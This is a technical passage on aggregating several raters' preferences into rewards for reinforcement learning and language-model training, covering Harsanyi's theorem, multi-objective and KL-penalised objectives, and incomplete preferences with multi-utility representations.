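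The proof represents each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value under any reward is the inner product of that reward with this list, so it is linear in the list. Pareto indifference requires the objective to rank two policies equally if they have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, so the scalar reward must give them equal values. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the scalar value must then be a linear function of J₁, …, Jₖ.

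The complication is that policies can produce only some of the possible lists. Skalse and Abate start from one achievable list and use the fact that small enough moves away from it are achievable too. Linearity then extends the conclusion to larger moves. (They cite a lemma that the set of achievable lists is open, which can't be quite right, since policies that never randomise lie on its boundary. But the argument works from any interior point.)

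Harsanyi's theorem doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning because, as the paper states it, the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and a premise that covers every lottery over them. In reinforcement learning the outcomes are whole trajectories, of which there may be infinitely many, and only some lotteries over trajectories come from a policy. The theorem is false in general when there are infinitely many outcomes and the premise covers only some lotteries, so a new proof was needed. The original theorem does apply to a chatbot that writes one answer of limited length, because there are finitely many answers and a policy can in principle give them any probabilities. The new proof matters more for agents that act over many steps.

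### Objectives that no scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four objectives and find that a scalar reward can't reproduce any of them, except in degenerate cases.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By J₁, using J₂ to break ties, then J₃, and so on | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exact reverse |
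| Maximin | By the smallest of J₁, …, Jₖ | The same reward gives the smallest value under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many of the Jᵢ reach their thresholds cᵢ | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Constrained | By J₁ until it reaches c, then by J₂ | The two rewards rank policies identically, or J₁ never exceeds c, or J₁ never falls below c |

A very large weight on the first reward can't reproduce a lexicographic ordering. With weights of 1,000 and 1, a policy that loses 0.0005 on the first reward and gains 1 on the second still has a higher weighted sum. Any positive weights let a gain on the second reward make up for a small enough loss on the first, which a lexicographic ordering never allows.

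Many developers want the most helpful model that is safe enough, which resembles the constrained objective. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models this way, maximising one objective subject to lower bounds on the others. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models got higher rewards than the baselines.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a single scalar reward. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives, and sketch a method for optimising any differentiable function of J₁, …, Jₖ by adjusting the policy along that function's gradient. The premise that the aggregate maximises expected utility comes from the decision to train on one scalar. That decision is convenient, but this is no reason to think that a group's preferences *should* have this form.

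### Why the whole ordering matters

The theorem would fail if a reward only had to make a chosen policy optimal. Any policy that picks a definite action in each state is optimal under a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the whole ordering of policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, for a similar reason.

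A developer who cares only about the final policy could reject this standard. But even then, a policy that randomises can't be the only one that maximises expected reward. If a mixture of two answers has the highest expected reward, each answer alone has the same expected reward.

Ada's utility is 1 for the long answer about the necklaces and 0.7 for the short one, while Ben's is 0.5 for the long answer and 1 for the short one. If the policy gives the long answer with probability p, Ada's expected utility is 0.7 + 0.3p and Ben's is 1 − 0.5p. The smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 37.5%, where both raters get 0.8125. A maximin designer wants exactly this mixture, but a scalar reward can at best make it tie with every other mixture of the two answers. Weights of 5 for Ada and 3 for Ben produce this tie, since both answers then score 6.5.

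### Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum

Those weights illustrate another argument for weighted sums, one easy to confuse with Harsanyi's. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one rater without being worse for another. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assume that an agent can mix policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout. A rater's expected utility from the mixture is then the average of the expected utilities from the policies in it.

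Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the raters' expected utilities. Because policies can be mixed, the points form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) finds this shape for discounted rewards, and Luo and Pappas find it for long-run average rewards in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026). A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the boundary, so a hyperplane (a flat surface) can touch the shape there with the whole shape on one side. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives the weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum of utilities than this one.

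Critch and Russell allow a weight to be zero, so a policy can maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto-optimal. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two options that are both worth 0.8 on one objective but 0.2 and 0.7 on the other. If all the weight is on the first objective, the two options tie, even though the second is better. Qiu and colleagues prove that with strictly positive weights, the policies that maximise the weighted sum are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones.

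Their result requires policies that can randomise. Suppose the model must give one fixed answer, and one option is the middling answer, worth 0.75 to Ada and 0.6 to Ben. That answer is Pareto-optimal among fixed answers, because Ada prefers it to the short one and Ben prefers it to the long one. But no weights make it the best, because both raters would prefer a coin flip between the long and short answers.

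The hyperplane argument describes policies but doesn't require the designer to choose them by any particular rule. Luo and Pappas prove that if a rule always favours improving one objective when the others stay the same, its best policy is Pareto-optimal, whether or not the rule is linear. That policy therefore also maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. But the designer may have to apply the nonlinear rule first to find those weights, and the weights may change when the options do. Harsanyi's theorem is stronger because it shows that one set of weights reproduces the aggregate's whole ranking.

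The difference matters when a designer applies a nonlinear rule to each prompt separately. Suppose a second prompt, as common as the first, has one answer worth 1 to Ada and 0 to Ben, and another worth 0 to Ada and 0.5 to Ben. Maximin gives Ada's favourite a probability of one third, and the weights that support this mixture are 1 for Ada and 2 for Ben, compared with 5 and 3 for the first prompt.

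Because the weights differ between the prompts, the policy can be changed in a way that benefits both raters. Suppose the probability of the long answer on the necklace prompt falls by 20 percentage points, and the probability of Ada's favourite on the other prompt rises by 10. Ada loses 0.06 on the first prompt and gains 0.1 on the second, while Ben gains 0.1 and loses 0.05. Both are better off overall, so applying maximin to each prompt separately produced a policy that both would agree to change. Pareto optimality across all prompts requires using the same set of weights for each. A designer can still use maximin, but has to apply it to the raters' expected utilities over the whole mix of prompts.

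### Fixed weights in language-model training

Reducing several objectives to one number is called scalarisation, and *SURF* (2026) describes it as widely used, including in language-model alignment. Small changes in the weights can cause large jumps in the policy. With only the necklace answers available and no KL penalty, the policy always gives the long answer if the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's is above 5:3, and always gives the short one if the ratio is below that. A developer who tries evenly spaced weights may therefore find only a few distinct policies. *SURF* proposes adjusting the weights so that the solutions cover the Pareto-optimal trade-offs evenly.

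Papers on alignment often make the stronger complaint that weighted sums can't reach optimal trade-offs in non-convex regions, whatever the weights. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes it, as do Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. But there are no such regions if policies can be mixed freely. Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to the map from a network's parameters to its performance. This is plausible, since averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their response probabilities, and a single network may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies. However, a developer could recover the missing mixtures by training two networks and picking one at random at the start of each conversation, though this requires running two models.

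Lu and colleagues let the weighting change during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their methods increases the reward whenever training finds a new Pareto-optimal trade-off. They compared it with fixed weights across three training algorithms and three sets of weights. In the best case, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, responses shortened from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity improved slightly. But all three measures improved in only four of the nine comparisons. They report stronger results for another method, which sets the weights from the gradients of the objectives.

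These gains don't establish that the fixed weights missed a non-convex region. Lu and colleagues also found that some objectives are easier to learn than others, so training with fixed weights keeps putting effort into objectives that have stopped improving. Changing the weights could help for that reason alone. Comparing their models with coin-flip mixtures of the fixed-weight models would help separate the two explanations.

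### Raters who discount the future differently

Skalse and Abate assume that all the rewards share one discount factor. Pitis shows what goes wrong when they don't, using an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value fades quickly. Work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

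| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. Under a Markovian reward, playing once and then working can't be the only optimal plan, because there is only one state and there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in the same state.

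Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem by showing that the following conditions cannot all hold together. The individuals and the aggregate all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking. The aggregate also satisfies Pareto indifference. The aggregation works for any individual preferences and gives every individual some influence.

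By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate's value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights wᵢ in every state. Suppose two plans begin with the same action and differ only afterwards, and their values tomorrow differ by ΔVᵢ for individual i. Today, that individual discounts the difference to γᵢΔVᵢ, so the aggregate difference today is the sum of wᵢγᵢΔVᵢ. But the aggregate has its own discount factor γ₀, so this difference must also equal γ₀ times the sum of wᵢΔVᵢ. If the individual differences can vary independently, the two expressions always match only if wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ₀ for every i. Since no weight is zero, everyone must have the same discount factor.

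Pitis's remedy keeps the weighted sum but multiplies each individual's weight by that individual's discount factor after each step, so the weights depend on the past. In the example, play and work start with weights of 1 each, and after one step the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

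The agent can do this without remembering its whole history by adding one number per objective to the state, recording how much that objective's weight has changed. The reward is Markovian again in this enlarged state. But the less patient objective soon loses its influence. After ten steps, play's weight relative to work's is about 0.3% of its starting value. Pitis worries that this makes later decisions serve the preferences people had at the beginning, and suggests gradually restoring the original weights, which sacrifices some consistency.

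None of this affects a reward for a single complete answer, because that reward involves no discounting. It could matter for an agent working on a long project if its raters disagree about how bad a delay is.

### What the KL penalty does to the premises

The standard objective for training a language model also subtracts a penalty, (1/β)·KL(π‖π_base), for moving away from the base model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this makes the objective strictly concave in the policy, so it has a unique maximiser. We can use this to work out whether Harsanyi's premises still hold.

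Expected reward is linear in the policy, so the expected reward of a mixture of two policies is the average of their expected rewards. The KL divergence is strictly convex, so if the two policies differ, the mixture's penalty is smaller than the average of their penalties. The mixture's expected reward minus its penalty is therefore higher than the average for the two policies, which violates the independence axiom.

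For example, suppose the base model gives the long and short answers equally often, both have a reward of 0, and β = 1. Always giving the long answer and always giving the short one each score −0.69, while choosing between them by coin flip scores 0. Mixing the long-answer policy half and half with the short-answer policy produces the coin flip, which scores 0. Mixing the short-answer policy with itself changes nothing, so it still scores −0.69. The first mixture scores higher, so independence requires the long-answer policy to rank above the short-answer one, but the two rank equally. Independence depends only on how policies are ranked, so there is no other reward whose expected value would rank them the same way as this objective.

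*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) rewrites the objective as an expected reward, but only by including the penalty in the reward. The new reward for a response depends on how likely the policy is to give it, so it is not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which depends only on the outcome. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the objective as a constant minus 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. The objective therefore ranks policies by how close they are to that target distribution.

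The unanimity premise also fails. If both raters are indifferent between the long and short answers, they are also indifferent between always giving one of them and choosing by coin flip, but the objective scores the coin flip higher, which violates even Pareto indifference.

The penalty can also outweigh a change that every rater wants. Suppose all raters give one response a utility of 1 and everything else 0, the reward equals this utility, and the base model gives that response one time in a million. With β = 5, always giving it scores 1 − ln(1,000,000)/5, or about −1.76, while leaving the model unchanged scores almost 0. The optimal policy gives the response about 0.015% of the time, which every rater considers much worse than always giving it.

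Developers have reasons to accept this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats preserving the base model's distribution as a remedy for distribution collapse, in which a language model loses the variety of its original outputs. The penalty effectively adds an objective that the raters' utilities don't include. The penalized objective still ranks policies with the same divergence from the base model by their expected reward, so if that reward is a weighted sum with non-negative weights, no such policy ranks below another that every rater likes less. The penalty can override a unanimous preference only between policies that diverge from the base model by different amounts.

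## The case for an aggregate that leaves some choices unranked

A scalar reward can only rank the long answer above the short one, rank it below, or tie them. Another kind of aggregate could leave the two answers unranked. This means dropping completeness, the axiom that every pair is ranked or tied, for the aggregate and perhaps for the raters too.

Leaving two answers unranked differs from calling them equally good. Weights of 5 for Ada and 3 for Ben make the long and short answers tie. If someone then fixes a typo in the long answer, raising both raters' utility for it by 0.01, the long answer wins, even though Ben still prefers the short one by 0.49 and the typo had nothing to do with the disagreement. If the aggregate instead leaves the answers unranked, they stay unranked after the correction. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say there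 is a preferential gap between two options when neither is preferred to the other and they aren't equally preferred either.

A single person's preferences can have such gaps too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, and worry that an AI system with complete preferences would push people towards careers or social structures they have formed no preference about. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, point out that even when a person's preferences are complete, an observer may know only part of them. For example, a few dozen labels from Ben narrow down his utility function but don't fully determine it.

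### Sets of utilities and cones of approved changes

If a preference satisfies a slightly stronger form of continuity and all the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except completeness, a set of utility functions represents it. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility. If two functions rank p and q in opposite orders, the preference leaves the pair unranked. This is called a multi-utility representation, and the preference is complete exactly when one function is enough.

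The same preference also has a geometric description. In the minimum-reward example, rater 1's and rater 2's utilities are 1 and 0 for y1, 0 and 1 for y2, 0.4 each for y3, and 0.8 each for y4. Moving from y3 to y4 raises each rater's utility by 0.4, so both approve. Moving from y1 to y2 lowers rater 1's utility by 1 and raises rater 2's by 1, so they disagree about this change and its reverse. The changes that both approve form a cone, since doubling an approved change or adding two approved changes gives another approved change. For a complete preference the cone is a half-space, so it contains every change or its reverse. The cone of unanimous approval is narrower, and a change is a gap when neither it nor its reverse is in the cone.

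Many aggregates lie between unanimity and a single weighted sum. One kind ranks two responses only when every weight w in some range puts them in the same order, where w is rater 1's share of the total weight. The weighted sums for the four responses are w, 1 − w, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Range of w | Pairs ranked, out of six | Pairs left unranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (unanimity) | 1 | all except y4 over y3 |
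| 1/3 to 2/3 | 3 | y1 and y2, y1 and y3, y2 and y3 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5 | y1 and y2 |
| exactly 0.5 | 6 (y1 and y2 tie) | none |

With the second range, y4 beats every other response. A designer can therefore identify the best response without settling the weights, as long as the only pairs left unranked are among responses that rank below it.

### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

Danan and colleagues let the aggregate and every rater have incomplete preferences over lotteries on finitely many outcomes. Uᵢ is rater i's set of utilities, and U₀ is the aggregate's. These sets are convex, so they include all mixtures of their members. Their theorem has two parts.

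- Pareto indifference holds exactly when every u₀ in U₀ has the form

$$u_0 = \sum_i (\alpha_i u_i - \beta_i v_i) + \gamma, \qquad \alpha_i, \beta_i \ge 0, \quad u_i, v_i \in U_i.$$

- Pareto preference holds exactly when every u₀ in U₀ has the form

$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \quad u_i \in U_i.$$

The second part needs a technical condition, discussed below. Both the weights and the utilities that represent each rater may differ from one u₀ to another. If every rater has a complete preference, each Uᵢ contains one function and the aggregate is effectively a set of weight vectors, like the ranges in the table. If that set contains only one vector, the result is the weighted sum of Harsanyi's original theorem.

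The proof of the second part starts from Pareto preference, which requires the aggregate to approve any change that every rater approves. The intersection of the raters' cones therefore lies inside the aggregate's cone. The dual of a cone of changes is the set of utility functions that no change in the cone lowers. Duality reverses inclusion, because a larger set of changes rules out more utility functions, so the aggregate's dual cone lies inside the dual of the intersection. By a standard result, the dual of the intersection is the sum of the raters' dual cones, plus any limit points. Rater i's dual cone consists of non-negative multiples of functions in Uᵢ, plus constants (again with limit points), which gives the formula. If the raters' preferences are complete, each cone is a half-space and the argument reduces to Farkas's lemma.

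For Pareto indifference, the proof replaces each rater's cone with the changes that leave the rater indifferent. The dual then contains differences between utilities as well as sums, and these differences introduce the second utility and its negative weight.

There is a shortcut when each rater's set consists of all mixtures of finitely many utilities. In a working paper with the same title, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) treat each of those utilities as an artificial individual with complete preferences and apply Harsanyi's theorem to the enlarged group. If Ben is torn between two utilities, they replace him with two individuals, one for each utility.

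### One rater with two utilities of opposite sign

In an example from Danan and colleagues, rater 1 has one utility and rater 2 is torn between two.

| Utility of outcome | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (rater 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ᵃ (rater 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ᵇ (rater 2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₀ (aggregate) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The aggregate is u₀ = u₁ + 2u₂ᵃ − u₂ᵇ, which includes two utilities for rater 2, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. No weighted sum plus a constant can equal u₀ if it uses only one utility for rater 2. To match u₀ at w, the constant must be 0. Rater 1's weight must then be 1 to match it at y, and rater 2's weight must be 1 to match it at z. At x, rater 2's utility is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, but u₀ is 4.

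This aggregate satisfies Pareto indifference only because the raters are never both indifferent between two different lotteries. It fails Pareto preference when the choice is between a coin flip over x and w and a coin flip over y and z. Rater 1 is indifferent, since both flips are worth 0.5. Rater 2 prefers the second, which is worth 0.5 under both of Rater 2's utilities, while the first is worth 0.5 under one and −0.5 under the other. But the aggregate values the first at 2 and the second at 1. So a negative weight on one of a rater's utilities can make the aggregate go against the raters, just as a negative weight on a whole rater can.

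Even with non-negative weights, a designer can't always list the acceptable weights separately from the acceptable utilities. Danan and colleagues give an example in which the aggregate consists of two utilities, ¾u₁ + ¼u₂ᵃ and ¼u₁ + ¾u₂ᵇ, and their mixtures. Rater 2's weight is ¼ with u₂ᵃ and ¾ with u₂ᵇ, so combining every weight with every utility would describe a different aggregate.

### What the closedness condition does

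The technical condition is that the sum of the raters' cones of utilities and the constants is closed, meaning that it contains its limit points. Without this condition, an aggregate utility may be only a limit of weighted sums.

Danan and colleagues show this with an example in which rater 2's utilities form a disc. On four outcomes, let u₀ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and u₁ = (−1, 1, 0, 0), and let u₂ range over (1, s, t, −1 − s − t) for all s and t with s² + t² ≤ 1. Suppose u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + c for one of these u₂. Each utility function sums to zero, so the constant c must be zero. Adding the equations for the first two outcomes gives θ₂(1 + s) = 0, and the third outcome gives θ₂t = 1. Therefore θ₂ is not zero, so s = −1. Since s² + t² ≤ 1, t must then be 0, which contradicts θ₂t = 1.

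This aggregate still satisfies Pareto preference, and weighted sums can approximate it as closely as you like. With s = −0.9998 and t ≈ 0.02, weights of about 49 and 50 reproduce u₀ to within 0.01 on every outcome. Reducing the error further requires larger and larger weights on two utilities that nearly cancel.

This should rarely matter for reward models. Representations that satisfy the condition always exist if each rater's set consists of all mixtures of finitely many utilities, as it does when the candidates are a list of trained reward models. They also exist if some change, such as replacing gibberish with a sensible answer, is a strict improvement under every utility of every rater. They may not exist if a developer uses a rounded confidence region to represent uncertainty about each rater and there is no such shared improvement.

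### Dropping continuity as well

McCarthy and colleagues drop completeness and continuity but keep transitivity and independence. A preference then takes values in a partially ordered vector space. This covers multi-utility representations, where one vector is at least as good as another if it is at least as high in every coordinate. It also covers lexicographic representations, where the first coordinate that differs determines the ranking.

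Their theorem matches each unanimity condition with a property of the map from the raters' vectors to the aggregate's.

- Pareto indifference holds exactly when some linear map represents the aggregate.
- Adding Pareto preference makes the map positive, so if no rater's vector gets worse, neither does the aggregate's.
- Adding the strict part of strong Pareto makes it strictly positive, so if one rater's vector also improves, the aggregate's does too.
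- A fourth condition covers gaps. If one rater can't compare p with q and all the others find p at least as good, the aggregate must not find p at least as good. The map must then preserve each rater's gaps as well as their rankings.

If all four conditions hold and there are finitely many raters, one can choose the representations so that the aggregate's vector is the sum of the raters' vectors. The theorem also covers infinite populations, which could help a developer who models each rater as infinitely many possible types. For an infinite population, however, the map is no longer an ordinary sum.

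| Theorem | Completeness | Continuity | Aggregate under Pareto preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | assumed | assumed | one weighted sum |
| Danan and colleagues | dropped | assumed, slightly strengthened | a set of weighted sums |
| McCarthy and colleagues | dropped | dropped | a positive linear map between vector spaces |

Dropping continuity again allows an objective that Skalse and Abate showed no scalar reward can express. Suppose the aggregate ranks policies by Ada's expected utility and uses Ben's only to break ties. The map leaves each pair of utilities unchanged, and the pairs are ordered lexicographically. This map is linear and strictly positive, so the aggregate satisfies strong Pareto. But Ben has no influence unless Ada is exactly indifferent, so an aggregate that is linear in this general sense can treat raters very unequally. Linearity also no longer implies that a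 large enough gain for one rater outweighs a small loss for another.

Raters' own preferences can also be lexicographic. If Ada and Ben both put safety before style, adding their vectors gives an aggregate that puts total safety before total style. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its training pairs with a lexicographic rule. For questions that the supplied documents can answer, it compares two responses on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, and the first difference determines which response is preferred. Discarding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

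If each quality is pass or fail, a scalar reward with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduces this ranking of individual responses. But it can't reproduce a lexicographic ranking of lotteries, for the same reason that weights of 1,000 and 1 couldn't.

### Whether the raters' gaps must carry over

Under Pareto preference alone, the designer can make the aggregate complete even if every rater's preference is incomplete, by picking one utility for each rater and ignoring the rest. Suppose Ada and Ben are both torn between honesty and tact, and each has one utility for honesty and one for tact, the same two as the other. A reward that counts only honesty satisfies Pareto preference, although neither rater thinks honesty is all that matters.

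Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition called Pareto\* that rules this out. Under Pareto\*, if no rater ranks p at least as good as q, the aggregate doesn't either. They motivate it with a case where some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare the two. Pareto preference does not apply here, but everyone agrees that B is not at least as good as A.

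The theorem assumes that every utility of every rater ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, as Ada's and Ben's do for the long answer and the refusal. Pareto\* then holds exactly when, for *every* way of choosing one utility per rater, some utility in U₀ is a weighted sum of the chosen ones, with non-negative weights that aren't all zero. The designer therefore can't ignore any combination of the raters' utilities. This is the converse of the result for Pareto preference, where every utility in U₀ must come from some combination. If all raters share a utility, the aggregate must include it. For example, if Ada and Ben share one utility that favors honesty and another that favors tact, the aggregate must include both. If the raters share the whole set of utilities, Pareto preference and Pareto\* together force the aggregate to have that set too.

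Kurata and Nakamura also study a weaker condition, that the aggregate never ranks q at least as high as p when every rater strictly prefers p to q. With suitably chosen utility representations, this requires only that one of the aggregate's utilities be a weighted sum of one combination of the raters' utilities.

Pareto\* still gives some raters very little protection, because the weights in each sum can be zero for everyone but one person. If Ada has a single utility, an aggregate that copies hers satisfies both Pareto\* and Pareto preference, whatever Ben prefers. Strong Pareto excludes this by making Ben's preference count when Ada is indifferent. In their companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Kurata and Nakamura find that Pareto\* leads towards impossibility when raters also have different sets of beliefs.

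When raters have complete preferences but disagree, both Pareto\* and the fourth condition of McCarthy and colleagues permit a single weighted sum. Leaving the long and short necklace answers unranked therefore requires another principle, that the aggregate should rank one option at least as high as another *only* if every rater does. Together with Pareto preference, this principle makes the aggregate's cone exactly the intersection of the raters' cones, so the aggregate retains every non-negative weight vector.

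The main attraction of this principle is that it doesn't require comparing utilities between people. Moving from y1 to y4 lowers rater 1's utility by only 0.2 and raises rater 2's by 0.8, but multiplying rater 1's utilities by ten would make the loss 2 without changing any of their preferences. Ranking y4 above y1 therefore requires some comparison of the two scales, even if only a rough one like the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The drawback of avoiding such comparisons is that one rater's slight preference can block a ranking that everyone else feels strongly about. If the raters are exactly opposed, the aggregate may rank nothing at all, and an example from McCarthy and colleagues shows that even this satisfies all four of their conditions.

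The scalar theorem therefore depends on more than unanimity. If the raters' preferences and the aggregate are all complete and satisfy expected utility theory, the aggregate must use a single weight vector. Without completeness, it must use a set of weight vectors, and without continuity, a linear map. The designer can still choose a single weight vector in these cases, but needs a reason other than unanimity.

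### Reward models with several outputs

Some developers already train reward models that output a vector of scores. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives each alignment objective its own reward and its own estimate of future reward throughout training. *Pragma-VL* (2026) trains a reward model for multimodal systems that outputs separate scores and a weighted total, then uses the total to train the policy. That model predicted preferences more accurately than a version with a single output. But the total ranks every pair of responses, so the policy is never trained on an incomplete ordering.

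The outputs in such models usually stand for objectives like helpfulness and safety, not individual raters. The theorems can connect these objectives to raters if each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the outputs with uncertain weights. Each rater then has a multi-utility representation, and any aggregate that satisfies Pareto preference is also a set of weighted sums of the outputs.

An ensemble of reward models could also serve as the set of utilities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The ensemble matched the annotators' votes better than an ideal single reward that always picks the majority's choice, and its members ranked new responses in distinctly different ways. Treating such an ensemble as a multi-utility representation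 would mean ranking two responses only when all eight models agree. This ignores the vote shares that the ensemble was built to capture, and it is sensitive to error. If all raters agree on a pair, but each model independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, all eight get it right only 43% of the time. Some pairs would therefore go unranked because of training noise rather than disagreement among raters.

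Multi-objective learning also uses cones. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) relies on the fact that if a preference cone has finitely many flat sides, finitely many weight vectors generate its dual. Applying the range from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore requires checking only the two endpoints. *FraPPE* (2025) studies how to find the best options efficiently when a cone orders their average rewards, and uses cones of 90 and 120 degrees to show how the set of unbeaten options depends on the cone. With two objectives, the 90-degree cone is the unanimity case. If the 120-degree cone treats both objectives alike, it corresponds to weight shares between about 21% and 79%, which is just narrow enough for y4 to beat y1 and y2.

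A set of utilities also requires less data than a separate verdict for every pair. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two estimators in a case where a scalar reward explains the preferences. With K responses, the error bound is about √K times as large for the estimator that learns each pair separately, because it can't pool information across comparisons. Eight rewards per response keep much of the structure that allows pooling, while still letting some pairs go unranked.

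### Learning gaps from ratings

Ordinary comparison data can't show that a single rater leaves two options unranked, because the rater has to pick a winner or call a tie. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add a fourth label, "incomparable", for pairs where each option is better on some objective. They note that developers commonly discard such pairs as noise.

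Their model extends Bradley–Terry. Let δ be the list of differences in utility between two options on d objectives. Each label gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first preferred: half the sum of the differences
- second preferred: minus half the sum
- indifferent: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant β.

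Take two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first option is better by 2 on both objectives, the rater prefers it 66% of the time. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, the rater calls the pair incomparable 78% of the time.

The extra label makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four labels sensibly gives a convex loss, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data.

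The labels also don't fully determine the vector. They can identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they identify each one except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many vectors fit the labels equally well. Maximising the equally weighted sum of the learned rewards still gives the same policies as maximising the sum of the true ones, and weights close to equal give policies that are Pareto-optimal for the true objectives. This result gives limited support for equal weights, because the model already assumes that a rater's clear preferences depend on the unweighted sum.

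*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that a person may report preferring one policy to another if *some* admissible weight vector ranks it higher, whereas a multi-utility representation requires that *every* admissible weight vector does. By the first standard, the same person could report preferring y1 to y2 and y2 to y1, so a label would not be evidence that the aggregate should rank the pair.

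### Acting when the aggregate is silent

The obvious objection is that a chatbot has to give some answer. If the aggregate leaves the long and short answers unranked, the developer still needs a policy, and that policy will favour some raters over others.

The model could defer when raters disagree, but a refusal is also a response, and Ada and Ben both like it least. A system that refused whenever they disagreed would therefore choose the option they agree is worst. Asking the user which length they want works better here. If the extra turn lowers each rater's utility by 0.1, both get 0.9, compared with 0.85 and 0.75 from a coin flip between the answers. Both therefore prefer asking, and an aggregate that respects unanimity must rank it above the coin flip. Asking helps because each person can have a different answer. It can't settle a disagreement about what the model should tell *other*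 people, as with the prompt about disciplining a pet.

Randomising between raters can violate unanimity, even though it looks fair. Suppose a developer draws one rater's reward at random for each conversation and maximises it. With y1 to y4, this gives y1 half the time and y2 half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average to each rater. Both would rather have y4 every time. Checking y1 and y2 separately would miss this, because neither is worse than another response for both raters. The developer has to check that no alternative is better for every rater than the lottery as a whole.

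A further rule can rank the options that the aggregate leaves unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three steps: evaluate the options on each value separately, make the values commensurable where the context allows, then decide. The second step might produce a lexicographic order or a constraint. A designer could also fix the weights or use maximin in that step.

Settling unranked choices one at a time is risky, though. Suppose an agent revising a draft currently has y4. It may swap y4 for y2, because the two are unranked, and then y2 for y3 for the same reason. But both raters think y3 is worse than y4. Such arguments, called money pumps, are a standard defence of completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, reply that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already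 turned down. This reply works, but the agent has to remember its earlier options, and a reward that scores each draft on its own can't express the rule.

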